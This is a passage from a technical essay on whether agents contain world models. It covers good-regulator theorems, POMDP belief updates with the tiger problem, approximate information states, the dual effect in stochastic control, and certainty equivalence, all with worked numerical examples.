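Their main theorem connects this idea to Bayesian filtering, a method of updating beliefs about a changing hidden state that includes the Kalman filter. An observer can treat each controller state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that map to it. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. They always update consistently, and they are unusually simple because the updates ignore all observations. In the settled tank, the error stays at zero, so the readings contain nothing new. The map is part of the analyst's description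 of the two systems, and Baltieri and colleagues contrast it with an explicit mechanism inside the controller.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues drop most of these assumptions and make the observer part of the theory. The observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combinations that the coupled system never leaves once it is inside. Any such group is called a *regulating set*.

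A thermostat with two internal states, on and off, can show how the theorem works. Suppose the room warms by 1 degree an hour when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree an hour when it is off. After each change, the thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. The system cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. If the good set is all temperatures from 19 to 21 °C, these four combinations form a regulating set.

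The observer can now interpret each internal state as a belief that the temperature is one of those that occur with that state in the regulating set. The observer attributes to the on state the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and to the off state the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change like those of a careful reasoner who may forget some of the evidence. After an hour of heating, "19 or 20" becomes "20 or 21". A reading of 21 then rules out 20 and switches the thermostat off. The belief attributed to the off state is still "20 or 21", which is less precise than the evidence allows but true.

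Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as an agent with beliefs and a goal. One function gives the agent's beliefs, and another gives the environment states in which its goal is met. The interpretation therefore separates beliefs from goals, but the regulator itself does not have to. For example, if a thermostat's owner changes its switching points to 15 and 17 °C, the observer has to reinterpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 15 or 16 °C, although the room heats and cools exactly as before.

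The attributed model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who rules out suspects as clues arrive, and leave how to measure the difference to future work. Their theorem covers every good regulator partly because it allows trivial models like the doorstop's.

### Shared information between world and regulator

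Ruffini defines a good regulator in a way that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. He treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs that interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a record. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of the record, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A regulator is good if the record has lower complexity than it would have had with the regulator switched off, and $\Delta$ is the reduction in bits.

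The regulator $R$ contains a model of the world $W$, in his sense, if it is shorter to describe the two programs together than separately. The saving is their mutual algorithmic information,

$$M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R).$$

Ruffini starts with a prior that favours short programs and asks which pairs of world and regulator could have produced the record. He proves that the probability of any pair is at most $C \cdot 2^{M(W:R)-\Delta}$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. If the regulator removed 20 bits of complexity ($\Delta = 20$), a pair with nothing in common ($M(W:R) = 0$) has a probability of at most about a millionth of $C$.

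This result requires neither linearity nor perfect regulation, but it is probabilistic, so a particular regulator may still succeed by luck. Ruffini also concludes that low shared information is exponentially unlikely overall, but a limit on each pair is not enough to show this, because there may be very many such pairs. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so applications have to rely on compression programs. Even an exact value of $M$ would be a single number and would not show which part of the regulator carries the shared information.

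### Recovering the dynamics from an agent's choices

A regulator with one fixed target may need very little information about its environment. Richens and colleagues instead consider an agent that accepts many goals as input, and they recover the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the state fully and chooses its actions without randomness. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$ limits its failure rate relative to the best possible performance.

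Suppose pressing a worn button opens a gate with probability 0.3. A researcher who doesn't know this figure asks an agent to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the gate open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The goals require different first actions, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. A capable agent chooses "more than 10" when $r$ is 10 and "at most 50" when $r$ is 50. The researcher repeats the test for every value of $r$ and finds that the agent switches near 30, which gives an estimate of 0.3 for the probability.

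An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate $\hat{P}$:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.068 if the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, and at most 0.0068 if it can handle 10,001. The error can be large relative to the probability of a rare transition, so an agent may be competent without having learned such transitions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model, because its choices can be optimal yet contain no information about the transition probabilities.

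In an experiment, a simplified version of the procedure recovered world models from agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The average error of the recovered models was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The procedure requires the researcher to know and choose the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Someone who knows only a network's policy lacks the world model needed for inverse reinforcement learning and the goal needed for their method.

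### Agents that cannot see the state

Full observation is a serious restriction here, because an agent that sees the state has nothing to estimate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this restriction and also allows the agent to choose at random. The estimated probability still converges to the true one as the sequences get longer, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices carry no information about the probability.

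Cifuentes calls the extension to partial observability somewhat counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the button and press it as often as required. The agent only has to know at the outset which outcome is more likely, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had limited time.

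So the theorem implies that the agent has information about the dynamics, but not that it also tracks the current state, as an LQG controller's estimator does.

The information about the dynamics may also be scattered. In principle, an agent could be an enormous table that lists an action for every combination of goal and history. No entry would contain the number 0.3. A researcher could recover it only by comparing the entries for different values of $r$, and each entry belongs to a particular goal. If the button wore down further and opened the gate only one time in five, someone would have to rewrite the entries for values of $r$ between about 20 and 30, along with those for any other goal whose best route had changed. Another agent might store the probability once and use it for every goal. If both agents made the same choices, the extraction procedure would return the same world model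 for each.

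## Is a belief about the world enough for choosing actions?

An agent that can't see the current state has to keep track of it, and outside the LQG problem a single best estimate may not be enough. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot lost in an office building. It is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. If the fourth and seventh floors are equally likely, the average is about 5.5, which is not a floor the robot could be on.

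The robot needs a *belief state*, the probability distribution over states given all its past observations and actions. The standard model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a finite set each of states, actions and observations, and three functions connect them:

- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$.
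- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The agent knows all three functions but not the state, and it tries to maximise its expected total reward. The dynamics don't have to be linear, and the reward can be any function of state and action.

### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$. Its new belief is

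$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum is a prediction of where the action has led. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A Kalman filter predicts and corrects in the same way, but it stores only a mean and a covariance. The reward function $R$ does not appear in the formula.

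Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would hit a wall stays where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the other three cells. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so its beliefs in cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. If someone moved the reward to cell 1 without changing how the cells look, the same moves and observations would produce the same beliefs.

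### Why the belief is sufficient

The proof that an agent can forget everything except its belief works backwards from the last decision. For that decision, the expected reward of action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Two agents with the same belief therefore rank the actions identically, even if their histories differ.

Now suppose that with $n-1$ decisions left, the best achievable reward depends on the history only through the belief, and call it $V_{n-1}(b)$. With $n$ decisions left, the agent's prospects after action $a$ consist of an immediate reward and a new belief. The current belief determines the expected immediate reward. It also determines the probability of each observation, which is the denominator of the update formula, and the update then gives the new belief $b_{a,o}$. So

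$$V_n(b) = \max_a\left[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The right-hand side uses nothing from the history except $b$, so the claim holds for $n$ decisions too, and by repetition for any number.

*A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) credits Striebel's *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* (1965) with proving that a belief about the world is enough for choosing actions in a wide class of control problems. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) treated the problem with a finite number of decisions. Since then, researchers have been able to convert a POMDP into an ordinary decision problem by treating the agent's belief as the state, which the agent can observe.

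In the converted problem, the agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that it is somewhere good. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that the agent can't choose its beliefs. The estimator computes them from a correct model, so when the agent assigns probability 0.8 to being in a good state, it is there 80% of the time. This answer depends on the model being correct, because with a wrong model the reward the agent expects can differ from the reward it gets.

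The proof also requires that the sensor's current error not depend on its past errors. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, a 2002 term paper that he later posted online, Kreidl (2025) works out which dependencies leave the proof valid. If a sensor tends to make the same error several times in a row, old readings help predict the next reading even when the agent knows the state. A designer can usually fix this by adding the sensor's condition to the state.

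The optimal policy for a POMDP therefore has the two-part form, but the separation is weaker than in the LQG problem. As Kreidl notes, the estimator's design still depends on the dynamics and the sensors but not on the cost or the control law. The control law, however, has to act on a whole distribution instead of a best guess. Its designer also has to know how good the sensors are, because the equation for $V_n$ contains the probabilities of future observations.

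### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues show how such a control law behaves in a two-state example. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which brings a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time.

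At first, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. A sound from the left raises it to 0.85, and a second sound from the left raises it to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2} = 0.97.$$

If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

With one decision left and a belief of $b$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door gives an average reward of $10b - 100(1-b)$. This is higher than the −1 for listening when $b$ is above 0.9. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were only 20, the threshold would be 0.63.

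| Sounds so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right door, tiger costs 100 | Value of opening the right door, tiger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | −5 |
| One from the left | 0.85 | −6.5 | 5.5 |
| Two from the left | 0.97 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

Changing the penalty does not affect the beliefs in the second column. It only moves the boundary between the beliefs at which the agent should listen and those at which it should open a door.

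The table also shows that a best guess is not enough for choosing actions. After either one sound or two, the agent's best guess is that the tiger is on the left. But when the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 100, the agent should listen again after one sound and open the right-hand door after two. A control law that received only the best guess could not distinguish the two cases.

The boundary also depends on the sensor. Suppose two decisions are left, and the tiger moves behind a random door whenever the agent opens one. The agent should then listen first at any belief between 0.02 and 0.98, because a sound can still improve the final decision. If the sounds were unrelated to the tiger's location, that range would shrink to 0.1–0.9.

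### Beliefs that are too large to compute

The tiger problem has two states, so a single number describes the belief. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million states, and a belief has to assign a probability to each one.

Choosing actions is harder still, because a plan for several steps has to specify what the agent will do after each possible observation. In the tiger problem there are 27 such plans for two decisions and more than 14 million for four. The value of any one plan is an average over states, weighted by the belief, so its graph against the belief is a straight line (or a flat surface when there are more than two states). The best achievable value at each belief is given by the highest line at that point. Smallwood and Sondik used this fact in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) to compute optimal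 policies exactly.

An algorithm can discard every plan that is never the best, which leaves only five of the 27 two-step plans. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states. Later methods plan for a sample of beliefs and give an approximate answer. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues note in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that exact algorithms take exponentially long in the worst case.

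A controller can sometimes do without the belief. If the tiger problem goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until one side has produced two more sounds than the other, and then open the opposite door. A counter with five settings (level, one ahead on either side, and two ahead on either side) can carry this out without storing any probabilities. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the lead has to be five sounds, so the counter needs more settings. For some other problems, no finite controller is optimal.

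This saving makes the agent less general. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were only 20, an agent that opened a door after a single sound would earn an average of 2.25 per decision, against 1.74 for one that waited for a lead of two. The best counter would then have three settings instead of five. An agent that stored the belief could keep its estimator and change only the threshold, whereas an agent with a counter would need a different counter.

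### When the agent sees its reward

The update formula omits reward partly because the agent's history doesn't include it. In Monahan's survey, the data for a decision are the initial belief and the past observations and actions. *Sondik, et al., 1973* (2016), a summary of Smallwood and Sondik's paper, lists the assumption that the agent doesn't observe its reward directly, but adds that the extension to observed rewards is straightforward.

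In many tasks the agent does see its reward, for example as a score on a screen. Suppose the tiger stays where it is after the agent opens a door. An agent that opens the right-hand door and receives 10 now knows that the tiger is on the left, and ignoring this would be a mistake. If $r$ is the observed reward, the update becomes

$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,\Pr(r\mid s,a)\,b(s),$$

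where the symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The estimator now contains information about the reward function. If the owner changed the payoffs so that both doors paid 10, a payoff of 10 would no longer say anything about the tiger. An estimator built for the old payoffs would go on drawing a firm and possibly false conclusion from it.

Whether this mixes the goal into the estimator depends on whether a new goal also changes the payoffs that the agent observes. Suppose the payoff is ten coins and the owner starts to prefer fewer coins. The coins are as good a clue to the tiger's position as before, so only the control law has to change. The estimator needs a model of how the payoff depends on the state, but not of whether the payoff is desirable. An engineer can therefore treat the payoff as another sensor reading and keep estimation separate from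 control. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent usually receives the same number that it is supposed to maximise. A new goal then changes the evidence too, so the estimator also has to change.

### Smaller summaries must predict reward

A belief state often contains more than the task requires. Subramanian and colleagues ask what a smaller summary has to preserve. They call a summary $z_t$ of the history $h_t$ an *information state* if it passes two tests for every history and action:

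$$E[R_t\mid h_t,a_t] = E[R_t\mid z_t,a_t],$$
$$\Pr(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t) = \Pr(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

The summary must be as good as the full history for predicting the next reward and the summary's own next value. The backward proof for beliefs uses only these two properties, so it works for any information state. The full history is trivially an information state. The belief is also one, as is the Kalman filter's estimate in the LQG problem.

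The belief passes the reward test for every reward that depends on the state and the action, so it can serve any such goal. A smaller summary may pass for one reward and fail for another. Take a robot in a room with a television that shows random pictures. If the reward depends only on where the robot is, its position is an information state. The robot can forget the pictures, even though it can't predict what its camera will record next. If the reward later depends on reporting what is on the screen, the position alone fails the test.

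So Amir and colleagues are right that, for summaries of this kind, the goal determines which distinctions enter the state. But a change of goal doesn't always require a new summary. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine that wears out unseen between inspections. The controller needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. That pair is still an information state when the costs of inspection and repair change.

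*Predictive state representations* are summaries that are asked to predict only future observations, which keeps the goal out of their definition. Subramanian and colleagues point out that these summaries do not necessarily predict rewards. For example, one of the agent's actions might flip a hidden switch that affects the reward but nothing that the agent observes. A summary that predicts only observations could leave out this switch, which a belief would track.

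A summary that an agent learns from data will rarely pass both tests exactly. An *approximate information state* may mispredict the expected reward by up to $\varepsilon$ and the distribution of its own next value by up to $\delta$. Subramanian and colleagues prove that the best policy based on such a summary loses at most

$$2\left(T\varepsilon + \delta\sum_{t=2}^{T}\rho_t\right)$$

in total reward over $T$ steps, compared with the best policy that uses the full history. Here $\rho_t$ measures how strongly the predicted future reward varies from one value of the summary to another. Suppose that there are ten steps, actual and predicted rewards all lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If the predicted probability of any event concerning the next summary is off by at most one percentage point, the loss is at most 1.1 out of a possible 10.

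*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives a related definition for agents that observe their costs and plan for the worst case instead of the average. The summary must allow the agent to predict which costs and next summaries can occur together. Predicting them separately is not enough, because a cost and a next summary may each be possible but not in combination.

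Subramanian and colleagues propose learning an approximate information state by adjusting the summary and its predictions to minimise a weighted sum of $\varepsilon^2$ and $\delta^2$. The first term measures errors in predicting one particular reward function. If the owner changes the reward after training, the same summary may have a much larger $\varepsilon$. If the summary has discarded information that the new reward depends on, a new control law can't recover it.

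## What happens when actions also gather information?

The agent in the tiger problem can give up some reward to listen, an action that leaves the tiger where it is and only improves the agent's belief about its location. An LQG controller never has a reason to make this trade, because its actions don't change how uncertain it will be. Many real actions can change the controller's future uncertainty as well as the state. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, call this the *dual effect*, a term introduced by the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum around 1960.

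### Caution and probing

Suppose a room is 1 degree too warm, and its owner has just installed a heat pump of unknown strength. The next temperature, measured from the target, is

$$x_1 = x_0 + bu + w,$$

where $x_0 = 1$, $u$ is the action (negative for cooling), $b$ is the pump's strength and $w$ is noise with variance 1. The controller's belief about $b$ is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, so it can't even rule out that someone wired the pump backwards. The cost is $x_1^2$.

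A certainty-equivalent controller treats $b$ as exactly 1 and chooses $u = -1$. But the expected cost is

$$E[x_1^2] = (1+u)^2 + u^2 + 1,$$

where the middle term comes from the uncertainty about $b$ and grows with the size of the action. The minimum is at $u = -0.5$.

| Action $u$ | Expected cost | Variance of $b$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.2 |

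On average, the certainty-equivalent action is no better than leaving the pump off. The reason for acting more gently is called *caution*.

The last column assumes that the controller reads $x_1$ exactly and updates its belief about the pump, which reduces the variance to $1/(1+u^2)$. A stronger action reveals more about the pump because its effect stands out more from the noise. If the owner will need the pump again tomorrow, it may be worth *probing*, which means cooling harder today than caution alone would justify. Neither caution nor probing arises in the LQG problem, where the controller knows $b$.

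Bar-Shalom and Tse measured both effects in seven versions of a two-period problem in which the controller can see the state but doesn't know the gain $b$. They found the best first action by searching over candidates, with 10,000 simulated runs for each. In one version, the state starts at its target of zero, and a constant drift adds 3.5 to it in every period. The gain has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so the controller doesn't know which way its actuator pushes. A certainty-equivalent controller treats the gain as zero, so it leaves the actuator off in the first period, learns nothing about the gain, and leaves the actuator off again in the second.

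This policy has an average cost of 24.1, while the best first action, 1.67, lowers this to 17.6. By symmetry, −1.67 would work equally well, so the action's only purpose is to gather information about $b$. It raises the first period's cost from about 6.2 to 7.2, but it cuts the variance of $b$ from 0.5 to 0.06, and the second period's cost falls from about 17.9 to 10.4.

Caution mattered more in most of the other versions. With a mean gain of −0.5 and everything else unchanged, the best first action was 2.46, less than half the certainty-equivalent action of 5.30. The best first action was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one in five of the seven versions. The other exception was a version that did not penalize the state in the first period, which reduced the penalty for experimenting.

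Caution without probing can lead to a trap. For the heat pump, if $\hat{b}$ is the mean of the belief about $b$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the cautious law is

$$u = -\frac{\hat{b}\,x_0}{\hat{b}^2+\sigma^2},$$

while certainty equivalence gives $u = -x_0/\hat{b}$. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, describes how each law behaves when the true gain drifts and may change sign. The certainty-equivalent controller takes enormous actions whenever $\hat{b}$ is close to zero. The cautious controller acts weakly when it is uncertain, so its estimate gets worse and it acts more weakly still. It may stop acting for long periods, which Åström calls the turn-off effect.

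In simulations, a controller that planned for its own learning avoided both problems. Such a controller treats $b$ as another state variable, so its belief covers the pump as well as the room. The optimal policy probes exactly as much as is worthwhile, but it is very hard to compute. Åström reported that it could be computed with one unknown parameter, or two at most.

### Does every dual effect matter?

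In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse published an influential theorem about problems with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and any kind of sensor. It stated that certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the actions have no dual effect, meaning they never change the covariance of the estimation error. Nearly half a century later, Derpich and Yüksel found that certainty equivalence can hold even when there is a dual effect, so one direction of the theorem is false.

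In Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof, as in the LQG proof, the expected cost is the sum of a quadratic, which the certainty-equivalent action minimises, and a penalty for estimation errors. If that action also minimises the total, then either the penalty doesn't depend on the action or the same action minimises the penalty too. Bar-Shalom and Tse mistakenly ruled out the second possibility. They argued that changing the weight on control effort moves the certainty-equivalent action and leaves the penalty unchanged. But when the state estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero whatever the weight, so their argument doesn't apply.

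Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample uses this exception. The state is a single number with an initial mean of zero. The sensor returns only the sign of the state, and only at even steps. At the first step the estimate is zero, so the certainty-equivalent action is zero. Zero is also the best action for learning, because the sign is most informative when positive and negative are equally likely. If the next state is centred on zero, its sign removes 64% of the variance, but if the action shifts the centre by one standard deviation, the sign removes only 44% on average. The action therefore has a dual effect, but departing from the certainty-equivalent action would not improve learning.

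They also argue that the 1974 definition is too strict, because it requires that no sequence of actions, however bad, could affect the estimation error. Suppose a state starts within 1 of its target, disturbances never exceed 1, and the optimal control law halves the deviation at every step. The state then stays within 2 of the target. If the sensor is exact for deviations up to 3 and noisy beyond that, an action that pushed the state past 3 would make the readings less accurate, but the optimal controller never takes such an action.

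Derpich and Yüksel compare only the policies in a set that contains an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. If the covariance of the estimation error is the same under every policy in the set, certainty equivalence holds. The condition is useful when an engineer can check it for a large set without knowing the optimal policy. A set containing only the certainty-equivalent policy meets the condition trivially, but choosing that set requires already knowing that the policy is optimal.

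### A sensor that depends on the action

In a *bilinear* observation model, the controller's action affects how strongly the sensor responds to the state. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, mention robots that explore objects by touch and electrical instruments that alter the circuit they measure. With one variable, the reading is

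$$y_t = (C_0 + C_1u_t)x_t + z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is noise, and the reading arrives only after the action. The dynamics are still linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian, and the controller knows all the parameters.

Over two steps, the part of the expected cost that the first action can change is

$$\alpha u^2 + 2\beta\hat{x}u + \frac{\gamma}{(C_0+C_1u)^2+\kappa},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the state estimate and the Greek letters are constants that depend on the dynamics, the cost weights and the noise. The standard LQG action minimises the first two terms. The last term is the price of the estimation error that will remain, and it is highest when $C_0 + C_1u = 0$, because the sensor then picks up nothing but noise.

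In the worst case, the sensor goes blind at exactly the LQG action. With the parameters of Sattar and colleagues' one-variable example, that action is −0.05, and the expression above is then 0.65. Moving a little in either direction lowers it, so the controller given by the separation principle is at a local maximum of the cost. The two best actions, −0.25 and 0.14, both bring it down to 0.20. If the sensor goes blind only at some distant action, the LQG controller is close to optimal.

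The failure can also persist. If $C_0 = 0$ and the estimate starts at zero, the LQG controller applies no input, so it gets no information, and both its estimate and its input stay at zero. In a simulation of an object whose position sensor works better when the controller pushes harder, the pushes faded towards zero as the object settled. This did no harm with an ordinary sensor, but with this bilinear sensor the estimation error diverged.

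Sattar and colleagues prove that this can't happen if part of the sensor's response doesn't depend on the action and is enough on its own to track the state. In one simulated system of this kind, the separated controller even performed better than it did with an ordinary sensor.

### Two controllers with different information

The LQG proof also assumes a single controller that remembers all its past observations and actions. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed a problem with two controllers that each act once and can't communicate. The problem became a central example in the study of decentralised control, as Sattar and colleagues recount.

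The first controller sees the initial state $x_0$ exactly and can change it to $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The second controller sees only a noisy reading $y = x_1 + v$ and can subtract any amount $u_2$ from the state. The total cost is $k^2u_1^2 + (x_1-u_2)^2$, which penalizes the size of the first controller's action but not the size of the second's.

Suppose that $x_0$ has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a variance of 1, and $k^2$ is 0.04. If the first controller does nothing, the second can estimate the state from its reading with an average squared error of 0.96. If the first controller pushes the state to zero, the average cost is 1. No pair of linear control laws does noticeably better than 0.96.

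But the first controller can move every positive state to 4 and every negative state to −4. The second controller then only has to tell whether its reading came from 4 or −4, which is easy because the noise is small compared with the gap between them. The total cost falls to about 0.37, almost all of it from the first push. The first action has a dual effect, since moving the state also reduces the second controller's uncertainty about it.

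Witsenhausen proved that if either controller in this problem has to use a linear law, the best law for the other is also linear. He also proved that an optimal pair of laws exists and isn't linear, so an engineer can't reach it by starting with linear laws and improving one controller at a time. Nobody has yet found the optimal pair.

### How much does it cost to ignore the dual effect?

These examples show that certainty equivalence can fail, but most are small problems designed to make it fail. Åström reported that certainty-equivalent regulators, which keep re-estimating a system's parameters but never deliberately probe it, had already worked successfully in paper-industry processes, an ore crusher and a supertanker's autopilot.

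*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) helps explain why this can work. Mania, Tu and Recht prove that if an engineer estimates the matrices $A$ and $B$ from data and designs the controller as if the estimates were exact, the extra cost is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, provided the estimation error $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This is because an error in the model causes a roughly proportional error in the control gain, and near its minimum the cost rises only with the square of the gain error. If the state is visible in the one-variable LQG system with all weights and variances equal to 1, overestimating the actuator's strength by 10% raises the cost 0.14% above the minimum, and overestimating it by 20% raises the cost 0.54% above the minimum.

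The result also holds when the controller has to estimate the state with a Kalman filter. It is consistent with Doyle's finding that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins, because it covers only small errors, and how small they must be depends on the system and can be tiny. When the uncertainty is moderate, Mania and colleagues say a controller designed to be robust to model errors may be better.

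A controller that learns while it operates also has to generate informative data. The simplest method is to add random noise to the certainty-equivalent action. Researchers judge such methods by their *regret*, the total extra loss over $T$ steps compared with the best controller that knows the system. Noise with variance $s^2$ adds loss proportional to $Ts^2$. It also reduces the squared model error to about $1/(s^2T)$, and this remaining error adds a loss of about $1/s^2$ over the whole run. The sum is smallest when $s^2$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes the regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A run 100 times longer therefore has about 10 times the regret, or about a tenth as much per step.

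More sophisticated experiments can't improve this rate. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) prove in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that for any typical system and any learning method, there is a nearby system on which the method's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. Certainty equivalence with added noise matches this limit, including its dependence on the numbers of state variables and actuators.

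The reason is that controlling a system conflicts with identifying it. In the one-variable system, $A$ and $B$ are both 1 and the best control law is $u = -0.618x$, which shrinks the state to 0.382 of its size at each step. A system with $A = 1.062$ and $B = 1.1$ shrinks by the same factor under that law, so the controller can't distinguish the two, although the best gain for the second system is 0.639. It can distinguish them only by departing from the law that is best under its current estimates.

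So the dual effect exists even here, but adding a little random noise deals with it almost as well as any plan could. The online results behind this conclusion assume that the controller can see the state and knows the cost function. They also concern long runs, whereas Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller had two periods, and its cost was 37% higher than necessary. Simchowitz and Foster point out that the same random exploration can be disastrous in general reinforcement learning, where the time needed may grow exponentially with the length of the task. An agent that has to make a long series of correct moves before it sees anything useful is unlikely to do so by chance.

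### The evidence depends on the goal

In the heat pump example, the owner's goal affects the controller's action and therefore how much it learns about the pump. Suppose a second owner pays for electricity, so the cost is $x_1^2 + 2u^2$. The best action is now −0.25 instead of −0.5, and the variance of $b$ afterwards is 0.94 instead of 0.8, so the second owner's controller learns less.

But both controllers can update their beliefs with the same formulas:

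$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + u^2, \qquad \hat{b}_{\text{new}} = \hat{b} + \frac{\sigma^2u}{\sigma^2u^2+1}\left(x_1 - x_0 - \hat{b}u\right).$$

The price of electricity appears in neither. If the controllers swapped their records of actions and temperatures, each would reach the other's belief. The same is true of the bilinear sensor. Sattar and colleagues show that the Kalman filter still gives the exact distribution of the state, because the sensor's response $C_0 + C_1u_t$ is known once the controller has chosen $u_t$.

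The goal therefore influences the agent's actions and, through them, the evidence it receives, but the rule for updating on that evidence need not depend on the goal. Two agents with identical estimators may reach different beliefs about the same world because they pursued different goals, so a difference in their beliefs is not evidence that either estimator contains a goal.

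## When does the goal change what is estimated?

The two heat pump controllers could use the same updating formulas because each could take in every reading and store a complete belief, and its owner cared only about the average cost. If information or memory is limited, or if the owner especially wants to avoid large losses, the best estimator can depend on the cost.

### One bit for two variables

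Economists study limited information under the name *rational inattention*. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that an agent's actions can depend on its observations only through a channel of finite capacity. Earlier models of costly information usually let the agent buy only one kind of signal. In rational inattention models, the agent can choose signals of any form, and only their total information content is limited or costly (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*).

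The usual measure is *mutual information*, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. If a signal reduces the variance of a Gaussian variable from $\sigma^2$ to $e$, it carries $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/e)$ bits about that variable, so one bit cuts the variance to a quarter.

Suppose an agent has to estimate two independent variables, each with a variance of 1, and can take in one bit in total. Its loss is $w_1e_1 + w_2e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the mean squared errors of its estimates and its goal sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. With only one bit, $e_1e_2$ can't be less than 1/4.

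A small amount of information removes the same percentage of the error in whichever variable the agent uses it on. A hundredth of a bit, for example, removes about 1.4%. Information is therefore most useful on the variable with the larger product of weight and remaining error, and the agent should keep using it there until the two products are equal.

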